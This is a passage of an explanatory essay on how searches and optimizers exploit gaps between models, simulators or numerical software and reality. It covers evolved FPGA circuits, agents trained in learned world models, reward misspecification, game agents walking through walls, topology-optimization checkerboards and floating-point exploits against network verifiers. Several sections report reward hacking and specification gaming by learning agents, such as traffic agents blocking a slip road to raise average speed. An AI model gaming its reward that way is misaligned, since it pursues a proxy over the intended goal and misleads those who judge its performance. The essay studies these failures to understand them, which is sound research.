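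When the researchers loaded the evolved oscillator onto three other chips, it produced no output on two of them. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a different frequency from the original chip's. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, though it recovered as the chip cooled. After refrigeration, the circuit didn't start until the chip had warmed up for several minutes.

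This is much closer to the popular story about Thompson's circuit than Thompson's own results are. One likely reason is that the researchers moved a single circuit to different chips, while Thompson moved a whole population to another part of the same chip and could pick whichever member worked best there. The tasks and chips also differed. Each experiment tested the winners of only one run this way, so the results don't show how fragile evolved circuits usually are.

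*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a repeat of the original task, in which a circuit for telling tones apart evolved on an iCE40 chip. The set-up imitated the structure of Thompson's. Thompson's success therefore did not depend on some peculiarity of one chip from the 1990s. The two circuits may still keep time in different ways, because different physical effects can solve the same task. It took a separate investigation to learn even part of how Thompson's circuit worked.

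Modern tools could also make it easier to find out how often such circuits evolve. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, note that a single experiment can require 250,000 reconfigurations. Loading that many circuits would take about ten days at the 3.5 seconds each that Whitley and colleagues needed. The 2022 replication used a method that loads circuits more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches, which would reduce the loading time to about two hours. But playing five seconds of tones to each circuit would still take two weeks, so repeating the experiment many times would also require shorter tests or several chips.

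### The clock that Thompson took away

Digital logic describes a chip accurately only if designers follow certain rules. A gate needs a few nanoseconds to settle at 0 or 1, so designers use a clock, or some other form of coordination, to keep a gate's output from affecting its own input until everything has settled. Gates also have a noise margin, meaning they treat a slightly wrong voltage as a proper 0 or 1, which is why ordinary digital circuits hide the effects that Thompson's circuit used.

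Thompson deliberately left out the clock and let signals loop back at any time. No digital designer would expect a chip to behave as pure logic under those conditions. Thompson wanted evolution to use everything the silicon could do, and objected to treating hardware as just a fast way to carry out a designer's model.

The experiment therefore can't show that a search will break through a carefully maintained abstraction. The chip worked as its manufacturer intended, but Thompson had removed the precautions that make the digital description true. The physicists' carbon model similarly produced absurd results for arrangements outside the range they had in mind, although nobody there had meant to leave it. Thompson did establish that the gap exists beneath a sound commercial product, and that a fairly simple search can find and use it once the precautions are gone.

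Removing the clock also favored exploits, because it took away the obvious honest solution of counting clock ticks. When a clock is available, a circuit that exploits a subtle property of the silicon has to compete with that method, which already works perfectly. Without one, it may have very little competition. Honest solutions may still have been possible. Layzell describes an earlier circuit that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 gates with delays of about a nanosecond. It produced a slow 4 kHz signal by combining two fast oscillations of almost the same frequency, using only the gates and delays in the model. Later analysis showed that the circuit evolved on the real chip did not use this method.

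A fairer test of the systematic view would give the search a clock, enforce the design rules, and check whether the winning circuits still depended on hidden properties of the chip. Thompson came close to this in another experiment, in which he evolved a controller to keep a small robot away from walls and let evolution determine which parts of the circuit followed a clock. A mixture of clocked and unclocked parts solved the task. When Thompson forced the whole circuit to follow the clock, evolution failed. As the sloppy-implementation view would predict, it didn't find another way to use the hardware's physics. But the controller had only 32 bits of memory and a few other parts, so it may have been too small to solve the task by ordinary logic, and the search may have been too weak to find a more unusual solution.

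### Why the score had to be gradual

Before the successful run, Thompson had tried a simpler score that checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. Those attempts failed, presumably because the early circuits all scored equally badly, so selection couldn't favor the ones slightly closer to a solution. With the average voltage as the score, a circuit whose output dipped a little more often for one tone than for the other scored slightly better, and evolution could build on that difference.

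Layzell had the same difficulty with the oscillator. Transistors connected at random are very unlikely to oscillate, so the search made no progress when Layzell rewarded only oscillation. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. This gave evolution a starting point, but it also rewarded circuits for amplifying radio waves, and so was partly responsible for the exploit.

Whitley and colleagues found that most random circuits on their chip scored zero, often because nothing was connected to the output. So they drew circuits at random until one scored above zero, which usually took a few dozen attempts, and started evolution from that circuit.

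The NOT gate experiment shows that a search can sometimes succeed after a long period without useful reward. Evolution tried up to 100,000 circuits over 2,000 generations with almost no improvement, then reached nearly perfect performance in about 50 more. When Layzell restarted the search from the point where it had begun to improve, it succeeded every time, again in about 50 generations, so the hard part was finding the first slightly useful circuit.

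These experiments support the reply that evolution can easily exploit effects that come in degrees, but they provide little evidence about faults that give no reward until a search has got everything right. On a chip without a clock, almost any change to the wiring can shift a voltage or a delay slightly, so evolution has many small improvements to build on. A clocked circuit allows far fewer small improvements, because a gate that settles at 1 gives the same result however its voltage got there.

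## Experiments that vary the strength of the search or the size of the gap

Game reports and evolved circuits show that a search can find gaps, but they rarely show what a stronger search or a smaller gap would have changed. A few researchers have varied one or the other and measured the effect. Several of them worked with learned models, because they could change a model's errors by retraining it and compare its predictions with the game or task it imitates.

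### Adding randomness to a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play in a scenario from Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, to survive as long as possible while playing entirely inside these predictions.

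In early experiments, the controller kept the monsters from shooting and could also make a fireball vanish as it formed. It received the network's hidden state, the internal numbers the network uses to make its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to seeing the game engine's memory.

They then varied a setting called temperature. The network assigns probabilities to several possible next pictures, and a higher temperature makes the unlikely ones more common. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

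| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play averaged 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Raising the temperature to 1.15 made the model more random. The score in the model was less than half as high, but the controller survived more than five times as long in the real game. Extra randomness makes a trick less reliable because the same movement no longer always has the same effect. At 1.30 the model was too erratic to learn from easily, and the real score fell again.

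The result at the lowest temperature, 0.1, is weaker evidence about search than it appears in the table. The monsters never shot at that setting, whatever the player did, because the network kept producing its most likely prediction, in which no fireball formed. Almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100 there, so a high score did not require search. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on how the controller moved.

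### Repairing the model while the search stays the same

A more recent experiment, *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026), separates the model's errors from the search more cleanly. It used a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base, in games of up to 6,000 time steps. A network learned to imitate the game, and a policy trained by playing imagined games of 1,400 steps inside this network. Kieto counted the policy's wins in the real game against the built-in opponent. The policy never won from one side of the map, and neither did the built-in opponent when it played itself, so the win rates below are all for the other side.

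The first model seemed accurate when Kieto checked it on the kind of games it had learned from. It predicted about the right number of tower falls, and 71 per cent of the falls it predicted were real. On the trained policy's own games, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and only 29 per cent of them were real. Kieto retrained the model on real games played by the policy as it developed, which lowered the ratio of predicted to actual falls to 1.16 and raised the share of predicted falls that were real to 52 per cent.

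To measure the effect of the repair, Kieto froze both models and ran the same training in each, starting from a policy that won 53 per cent of its real games. After 40 rounds, the policies trained in the old model won 49.0 per cent and those trained in the repaired model won 58.2 per cent, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). The interval accounts for chance in the 600 test games per model but not for variation between training runs, of which there were only two per model. Still, the result is direct evidence that the same search is more useful when the gap is smaller.

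Kieto also observed what further search does in a faulty model. Two early runs rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six rounds. The collapse kept recurring, and the two runs needed nine resets between them. When Kieto made each change to the policy about a third as large, the collapse took just as many rounds. The model gave too much credit for gaining experience safely, and the reward penalized deaths, so avoiding fights looked like a good strategy. The reward was partly responsible, since the collapse came about ten rounds later without the penalty for deaths.

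No measurement inside the model gave a useful warning. The policy's reward in the model had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other internal measure had one stronger than 0.37 in either direction. The number of kills in real games had a correlation of 0.84 with wins. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), more encouragingly, found three measures that tracked a large learned model's prediction errors on about 9,000 recorded sequences from 200 tasks. But those were held-out recordings, whereas training kept pushing Kieto's policy towards situations that the model overrated.

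The model's errors may also have shaped how the policy played. Heroes died less than half as often in the repaired model as in the real game, and the final policy took too many risks in real games, with 3.3 deaths for every kill. But not all of the policy's behavior matches the model's errors. The model showed heroes using their abilities twice as often as they really did, yet the policy used its main healing ability no more often than the supplied opponent did. An earlier policy had also played in much the same style before the repairs. Kieto presents the connection as an inference and proposes testing it by either making stuns and deaths more realistic in the model or removing them from the real game, then checking whether the policy's style of play changes.

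In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) found a larger effect in four control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared two ways of learning a simulator, each with a million steps of experience in the task. They collected the experience for one by pursuing reward, and for the other by looking for situations that the simulator predicted badly. They then trained a new policy in each finished simulator and tested it on the task itself. Policies trained in the first kind of simulator failed on three of the four tasks, while those trained in the second came close to the best possible result on all four. This comparison doesn't show how many of the failures were exploits, because a policy can also fail if its simulator never gave it a chance to learn the task.

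A separate test measured the simulators' accuracy on a simulated pendulum. The method that sought out errors had a higher average error than the ordinary method, 0.076 against 0.055, but a lower error in the regions where the pendulum's motion was hardest to predict, 0.081 against 0.178. Choosing by average error alone would have meant choosing the simulator that was worse in those regions.

### Short and long imagined futures

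Some learned models show little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a program that plans inside a learned model, and compares the rewards it predicted with those it received on a task that involves swinging up a two-part pendulum. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the program planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives an error little time to grow before the next real observation. This agrees with the mathematical result that a less accurate model is safe only over a shorter horizon. But the comparison covers only one task, and *Dream-MPC* warns that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

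*WoVR* (2026) describes the opposite situation in robots that learn from imagined video. If every imagined attempt starts at the beginning of the task, errors build up until the model shows physically impossible movements, or even a success that could not have happened. Training then rewards the policy for pursuing these false successes. *WoVR* shortens the chain of predictions by starting many attempts near the critical moments of a task. Kieto's imagined games were far longer than the 15 to 20 steps typical of such methods, which may help explain why the collapses were so severe.

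### More capable agents and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept the fault in the reward fixed and made the agents more capable. They designed nine proxy rewards, each different from the true reward, across four environments: motorway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Their results are only an analogy for gaps beneath an abstraction, because the same failures would have occurred in flawless simulators.

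The experiments varied capability mainly through the size of the agent's neural network, which increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They also varied the length of training in Riverraid, the precision of the agent's actions in the traffic simulation and the quality of its information in the COVID simulation.

The true reward fell as capability increased for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at some network size. In one traffic task, the true goal was short journeys but the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the slip road stuck.

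The change is not always so clearly bad. In one COVID task, the proxy included health and economic consequences but left out political ones. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did better than the smaller network on the measures in its reward, and counts as a failure only because early restrictions may be unpopular.

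The other measures of capability had milder effects. As the traffic agent's control over acceleration became finer, its true reward fell while its proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing also slightly lowered the true reward without clearly changing the proxy. A designer watching only the proxy would have missed both declines. In Riverraid, with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues do not count this proxy among the five, so their tally understates the failures they found by varying something other than network size.

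More capability can also help when the reward is wrong. In another Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. Some agents in that task exploited a gap, a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game continues, which let them stay alive without flying or shooting. The bug was not one of the nine planned faults, so the study's main comparison does not show whether larger networks were more likely to use it.

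### Tuning the search itself

Developers can also strengthen a search by adjusting its settings. Programs that learn a model and plan inside it often have tens of settings, and choosing them usually takes an expert. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) automated the choice, with one search looking for good settings while another used them to learn a task. In an article about the same work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add that model-based methods are especially sensitive to tuning.

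One of the tasks was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in MuJoCo, the engine that OpenAI also used for hide-and-seek. The tuned agent got its high score from a strange way of moving that exploited the simulator. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, cites the case in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* as an example of over-optimization, in which odd features of a simulator produce very effective behaviour. Lambert also says the agent was included in DeepMind's collection of specification-gaming examples.

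The cheetah result is some of the most direct evidence that a stronger search can expose a gap in a widely used simulator. But it comes from one agent, so we can't tell from it how the risk grows with the amount of tuning. Automation may also matter apart from the extra search. An expert may reject a high-scoring setting after seeing the cheetah move strangely, while an automatic tuner that uses only the score will keep it.

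### A wall that players could walk through

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at the games company Electronic Arts built a small game level and deliberately left one wall without a collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops characters from passing through an object. They compared a scripted agent, which followed routes marked out in advance, with a reinforcement learning agent, which gained reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away.

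The scripted agent never used the shortcut. After 5 million steps of training, the learning agent wandered fairly evenly over the level, but by the end of training it walked straight through the wall on a nearly optimal path to its goals. In this level, agents reached 80 per cent of the highest reward after about 88 million frames, compared with about 300 million and 340 million in two levels that required jumping and climbing. Those levels differed in other ways too, but the shortcut was not hard to learn.

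The experiment also shows how exploration differs from optimization. Another version of the level had five places where a player would get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues identified all five by recording where the agents were when they ran out of time. The agents found these places by exploring, and because getting stuck earned no reward, training did not reinforce it. Using the gap left by the missing mesh did improve the score, so training could reinforce it once the agents had found it.

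A hole in a wall between an agent and its goal is about as easy to exploit as a gap can be. The agent needs no unusual sequence of moves, and every step towards the hole earns a reward. The scripted agent did not search, so the comparison shows that a learning agent can find a gap that an agent on a fixed route misses. It does not show how the chance of finding a gap changes between a moderate search and a strong one.

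### What the agent already knows

Two game-playing agents show that knowledge can lead an agent to an exploit or help it avoid one. In NetHack, the agent's 40 per cent success rate was due to a hallucination. In *Motif* (2023), a language model compared pairs of messages from the game and chose the one in each pair that suggested more progress. For example, it preferred a message about a staircase to one saying that the way is solid stone. A second model turned these choices into the agent's numerical reward.

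The agent was supposed to fight its way down to the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. According to Dharna and colleagues, it instead spent all its time on the first level looking for a yellow mold, which could make an ordinary monster look like the Oracle. The same gap had existed for every earlier agent, but the new agent had both a different reward and a stronger search, so the case doesn't show which of the two led it to the mold.

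*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an OpenAI experiment in Minecraft that gave agents with different starting points the same rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent with random starting weights earned almost no reward. One that started from a broad model of human play reached a reward of about 13. Another, whose model had been trained further on the opening minutes of the game, reached 25, making iron pickaxes in more than 80 per cent of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. A larger model, tested before reinforcement learning, crafted items 5.5 times as often after the same further training.

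Dharna and colleagues attribute much of the difference in reward to the recipe-book glitch, which they say kept the broadly trained agent from learning even the steps needed for a simple pickaxe. This doesn't fit well with the original paper. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* says the agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, and suggests that it got stuck because it was very unlikely to try smelting the ore. Mining iron ore in Minecraft takes a real stone pickaxe, not a phantom one. The two accounts may describe different training runs. If they describe the same one, the glitch probably explains less of the difference than Dharna and colleagues suggest.

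Agents also have to retain useful knowledge during training. The researchers penalized their agents for moving too far from their initial behaviour. Without this penalty, the agent with the early-game training stopped improving after about 100,000 games and obtained only basic items such as planks and crafting tables. The researchers suspect that it forgot how to make tools before it reached the point where tools earned a reward.

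### Steady pressure and sudden changes

A steady increase in capability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an agent's network grows through three sizes. Its best honest strategy earns 60, 65 and then 70 points, while its best exploit earns 40, 60 and then 80. Both improve steadily, but training keeps whichever scores higher, so the agent switches to the exploit only at the third size. If the exploit is worthless in reality, the true value of the agent's behaviour goes from 60 to 65 and then to zero. The traffic agents fit this pattern because merging smoothly and blocking the slip road are separate strategies, with few useful ones between them.

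The share of runs that end in an exploit could rise gradually with more search even if each run changes abruptly, because chance affects when each run switches. In the rare-bug example, any single search either picks the bug or doesn't, but the probability of picking it rises gradually with the number of candidates. None of these experiments includes enough runs at enough levels of search to plot this share for a gap beneath an abstraction.

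Prior knowledge changes the point at which an agent switches to an exploit. An agent that can already earn 90 points by doing the task as intended won't switch to an exploit worth 80, as seems to have happened with the Minecraft agent that knew how to craft. But knowledge can also enable an agent to use an exploit before it can do the task properly, which may be what happened in NetHack. Two agents with the same computing power can therefore behave very differently in the same faulty environment, and a designer can't tell which one will exploit it from the amount of search alone.

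This makes results from weaker agents a poor guide to stronger ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending a visible trend will miss some failures, and Kieto's policies were still improving in real games shortly before their performance collapsed. The surest check is to keep testing in the real environment, but that can take many trials. Kieto used about 38,000 real games just to choose between versions of the policy, which is practical for a video game but would be far harder with a physical robot.

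## Optimizers working on correct numerical software

Optimizers have also exploited programs without bugs. Engineering software represents continuous shapes, motions and quantities with a finite number of cells, time steps and digits, so even a correctly written program gives slightly wrong answers. Specialists have studied these errors for decades and usually know how large they get in ordinary use. On the sloppy-implementation view, optimizers should seldom exploit such software.

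### Checkerboards in structural design

In topology optimization, an engineer specifies the loads, the supports and the amount of material, and a program works out where to put the material to make the structure as stiff as possible. The program divides the available space into small cells. It uses the finite-element method, which tracks the movement of a few points, or nodes, on each cell, to calculate how the structure bends. It then shifts material towards the cells where a little more would add the most stiffness, and repeats the calculation.

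Many of the resulting designs had patches where solid and empty cells alternated like the squares of a checkerboard. As Sigmund and Petersson recount in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998), researchers at first thought these patches were some kind of optimal microstructure. In 1995, Díaz and Sigmund showed that the finite-element method greatly overestimated the stiffness of checkerboards.

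The simplest square cells have nodes only at their corners, which is too few to represent the severe local deformation where two solid cells touch at a point. If a checkerboard of solid and empty cells is stretched evenly, the two solid cells that meet diagonally at each node pull on it equally in opposite directions, so the forces balance without any node shifting further. Each solid cell therefore stretches in the same proportion as the whole pattern, and because half the cells are solid, the calculated stiffness is exactly half that of solid material in every direction. Real squares that met only at their corners would have almost no stiffness.

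A common technique makes checkerboards even more attractive. Searching is easier if cells can have intermediate densities, but manufacturers usually want each part of a structure to be either solid or empty. Programs therefore penalize intermediate densities by making a cell's stiffness proportional to its density raised to a power, often 3. With a power of 3, a uniform region at half density has one eighth of the full stiffness. A checkerboard uses the same amount of material but appears four times as stiff.

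Smaller cells do not help, because the calculation above gives the same result for cells of any size. The finite-element method becomes more accurate as the cells shrink, provided the structure stays the same. But an optimizer given smaller cells can make a smaller checkerboard.

Smaller cells also lead to more intricate designs, for a different reason. In one of Sigmund and Petersson's examples, a beam divided into 5,400 cells had a much more detailed structure than the same beam divided into 600. Dividing the material more finely generally does make a structure more efficient, so this is not an exploit. An engineer therefore can't tell a real improvement from a false one just by how strange the design looks.

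One of several fixes engineers have tried is to use cells with eight or nine nodes, which mostly prevents checkerboards but takes much more computing time. When the program penalizes intermediate densities, these cells work only if the penalty power is low enough, below 2.29 in one example. At that power, half-dense material has about 20 per cent of the full stiffness, which suggests that a checkerboard modelled with even these better cells appears to have about that much. The more accurate model reduced the error, but with a strong enough penalty the optimizer could still gain by exploiting it.

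The usual fix is a filter. In Sigmund's 1994 version, the program replaces its estimate of how much a cell would benefit from more material with a weighted average over that cell and its eight neighbours. This makes the search less likely to fill one cell and empty the next. Sigmund and Petersson call the filter very efficient but admit that it is a rule of thumb, and they warn that such methods may only produce "pictures that people want to see". Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, averaged the densities themselves before calculating the stiffness. With this change, Bourdin could prove that a best design exists, and the filter dealt with both the checkerboards and the dependence on cell size.

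### Wings that fit the test conditions

Aircraft designers can't calculate the drag of a wing in every condition it will meet, so they score each design in a few. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) examined how this affects the search for a better design. The search started from a wing cross-section that Drela had designed by traditional methods for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The first search minimized drag at a single level of lift and soon produced a very thin shape that nobody could build. Drela then held fixed the angles of the front and rear edges, the wing's tendency to pitch, and the thickness at two places.

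With these constraints, Drela ran the search with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free parameters describing the shape. Drag at the tested level of lift fell by as much as 13 per cent. But with each increase in parameters, the new shape beat the old one over a narrower range of lift, until that range almost disappeared. Drela concluded that the wings were getting considerably worse in practice.

At the low speeds of such an aircraft, air separates from the wing's surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches farther back. The bubble of stagnant air in between adds drag. The search had added a bump to the wing's surface, which filled the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes, and the bump then increases drag. Drela next scored the wing at two levels of lift, and the search produced two bumps. With six levels it produced six bumps, though these did less harm.

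Drela reasoned that with enough test conditions the bumps would merge into a smooth surface. The number of conditions would have to grow in proportion to the number of free parameters, which soon requires a great deal of computation. A second example, a wing section for speeds close to that of sound, turned out better. Optimizing it at one speed cut the drag at that speed by 37 per cent but raised it considerably at lower speeds. With four test speeds, the bumps were slight, and the result looked like a worthwhile improvement apart from a few awkward features.

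Drela blames how the problem was set up rather than the optimizer. The bumps are better explained by a badly chosen score than by a gap beneath the simulated physics, because they would have scored well even if the airflow had been calculated perfectly. But Drela kept the software fixed while giving the search more freedom in steps, and the harm grew with each step.

### Networks that depend on one solver's errors

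Sims's twitching creatures exploited the errors of Euler's method, and neural networks trained in the ordinary way can come to depend on them too. *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that classify an input by treating it as a particle in a current. The network sets the current's speed and direction at every point, and a standard solver follows the particle in small steps. Exact paths can never cross, because the current has only one direction at any point.

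When Ott and colleagues trained networks with large steps, the calculated paths did cross. Replacing the solver with a more accurate one, which should have made no difference, then sharply reduced the networks' accuracy. The networks had adapted to one solver at one step size. Below a critical step size, which differed between datasets, a more accurate solver no longer changed the results. The same thing happened on two artificial tasks and two standard image datasets, with both Euler's method and a more sophisticated solver.

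These networks gained no clear advantage from the errors. When Ott and colleagues tested a network with the solver used in training, its accuracy showed no clear trend with step size. This test therefore did not reveal the problem, and nothing in training strongly favored either kind of solution. To fix this, they measure accuracy with a more precise solver after every 50 training steps and reduce the step size if accuracy drops.

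### Computing with rounding errors

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. The common 32-bit format keeps its full precision down to about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces anything closer to zero with zero itself, so the order of addition can greatly change a sum near that limit. If the smallest positive full-precision number is 1 unit, the exact sum of 2.5, −1.6 and 1 units is 1.9. A computer that adds the first two numbers first gets 0.9, replaces it with zero and ends with 1. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6, replaces that with zero and ends with 2.5.

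OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, uses this quirk. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, which is a linear operation. Normally a nonlinear step follows, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without such steps, a stack of layers can compute only what a single layer can. But rounding small values to zero is also a nonlinear step, since it lets large signals through and blocks small ones.

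Foerster built a network of three linear layers to recognize handwritten digits. Trained with backpropagation, the standard method, it correctly classified 94 per cent of the training images and 92 per cent of new ones. Foerster then trained it with evolution strategies, the method that found the Q\*bert bug, and kept the signals small enough for rounding to matter. Accuracy rose to more than 99 per cent on the training images and 96.7 per cent on new ones, cutting mistakes on new images by more than half.

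Foerster's program divides the signals by 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷, to bring them into the range where rounding matters, and scales them up again at the end. The search therefore did not discover this gap by itself, but the experiment shows that evolution can make good use of a rounding error once someone has made it accessible. According to *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025), the programmer Tom Murphy has also trained a network whose only nonlinearity came from rounding.

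*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that floating-point networks without any nonlinear step can reproduce every function on inputs between −1 and 1, apart from the rounding of the function's values. It also proves that a program using only floating-point addition and multiplication can imitate any floating-point program that eventually stops. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) gives conditions under which similar results hold when the computer adds numbers in a different order. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

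### Proofs about exact numbers

A tiny change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Programs called verifiers try to prove that no change below a given size will make the network misclassify a particular image. Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run in floating point.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for images that fall into this gap. They started with 32 images from each of two datasets and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just prove it safe. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer. Then they adjusted the pixels at random, by no more than two ten-millionths of the brightness range at a time, and kept the adjustments that brought the network closer to a mistake.

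Jia and Rinard tried this on five standard ways of running the same network, each of which rounds differently. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified despite the proof. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, failed in half of its 64 cases, while the other four failed in about 20 per cent of theirs. Failures were therefore more common when rounding errors were larger, although Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved these images to the edge of what the verifier could prove.

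The verifier in that experiment used floating point for its own calculations, so it may have caused some of the failures. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) excluded this possibility by testing a formally verified program that calculates with exact fractions. Murray still found false guarantees for three ordinary networks, but only for changes to the input of between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. When the networks ran with 16-bit numbers, the false guarantees extended to changes thousands of times larger. With 64-bit numbers, they were limited to changes of around 10⁻¹⁵.

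Murray's search found no false guarantee for any of the three networks at the sizes people normally test, between 0.14 and 0.3. Murray then altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors. In the network for handwritten digits, Murray added a million to every signal in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect afterwards. The two steps practically cancel out in exact arithmetic, but in floating point they made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 images with a guarantee now had a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same alteration produced 204 and 370 such failures in the other two networks.

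Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that change their behaviour according to the computer they run on. One component calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. Other components respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. One network classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when the same processor handled them one by one. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected every trick of this kind.

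A designer who knows how the network will run can remedy this. Murray bounded the rounding error for every permitted image and gave a guarantee only when the network's answer was secure by more than that bound. For the handwritten digits, the share of images that were both correctly classified and guaranteed fell only from 95.40 to 95.31 per cent. For a harder set of colour photographs, it fell from 36 to 28 per cent. Murray's method gave no guarantees on the altered networks, which is the safe response.

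### Known errors that became decisive

Specialists already knew about most of these kinds of error. Textbooks on numerical methods cover rounding, and one of the fixes for checkerboards came from fluid-flow calculations, which had a similar problem. But knowing about an error did not help people foresee the results a search would produce from it. Researchers mistook the checkerboards for a discovery, and Drela doubts that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have predicted the six bumps.

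The errors had seemed small because ordinary work rarely ran into the cases where they are large. Few calculations involve numbers near 10⁻³⁸, and human engineers don't draw checkerboards of tiny squares joined only at their corners. Such a checkerboard has half the stiffness of solid material in simulation but almost none in reality.

The sloppy-implementation view is therefore wrong if it means that exploits require careless programming. Its defenders can reply that careful engineering includes choosing a method that suits the search, and that a single filter removed checkerboards as a class. They can also point out that people set up all of the rounding exploits. Foerster scaled the signals, Jia and Rinard dimmed the images, and Murray and Szász and colleagues built the faulty networks. Only the coarser errors, from cells and time steps, turned up in searches that weren't designed to find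 them. We would expect this if ordinary optimization cannot exploit an error that is small enough everywhere.

### What a gradient can detect

Gradient methods produced the checkerboards, the bumps and the crossing paths, so evolutionary algorithms are not the only optimizers that find such exploits. A gradient method calculates how the score would change if each parameter changed slightly, so it can follow an error in the formula it differentiates. The finite-element formula overestimates the stiffness of a checkerboard, so following its gradient leads to one.

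The software that calculates gradients for neural networks treats the numbers as exact, so Foerster expected rounding to be difficult or impossible to exploit with backpropagation. Evolution strategies use the actual scores, so they respond to anything that affects those scores, including rounding. Jia and Rinard likewise relied on random changes for the last stage of their search. But Murray's search used gradients and still found failures in the altered networks. A gradient can lead the search to the boundary between two answers, where a large enough rounding error may change the result.

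Gradient methods find fewer kinds of error, but they can search far more complicated designs. Drela explains that early work on wings used few parameters, largely because designers had to repeat the whole airflow calculation to estimate each one's effect. By 1998 a modest workstation could handle hundreds of parameters at once, and the strange shapes appeared as designers began to use that many.

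## Deliberate searches for faults in verified and hardened software

When software has to be exactly right, its developers may *verify* it by writing down what the program should do and constructing a computer-checked proof that it always does so. If careful work can eliminate gaps, verified software should have very few. Several groups have searched for faults in such software and in the tools that check the proofs. Because these groups were looking for faults, their results are evidence about whether gaps exist and whether a search can find them, but not about how often an optimizer with some other goal would end up using one.

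### Random programs for C compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers for C, the language of most operating systems. They used a tool called Csmith to write random programs, compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler used for it had probably mistranslated the program. This works only if a program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined.

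Csmith's developers reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years, including 79 in the widely used compiler GCC and 202 in another, LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, and the commercial ones did so within a few hours. One version of GCC treated 1 as greater than 255. The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, even though they already covered nearly all the code that Csmith's programs exercised. The bugs seem to have depended more on unusual combinations of features than on untested parts of the code.

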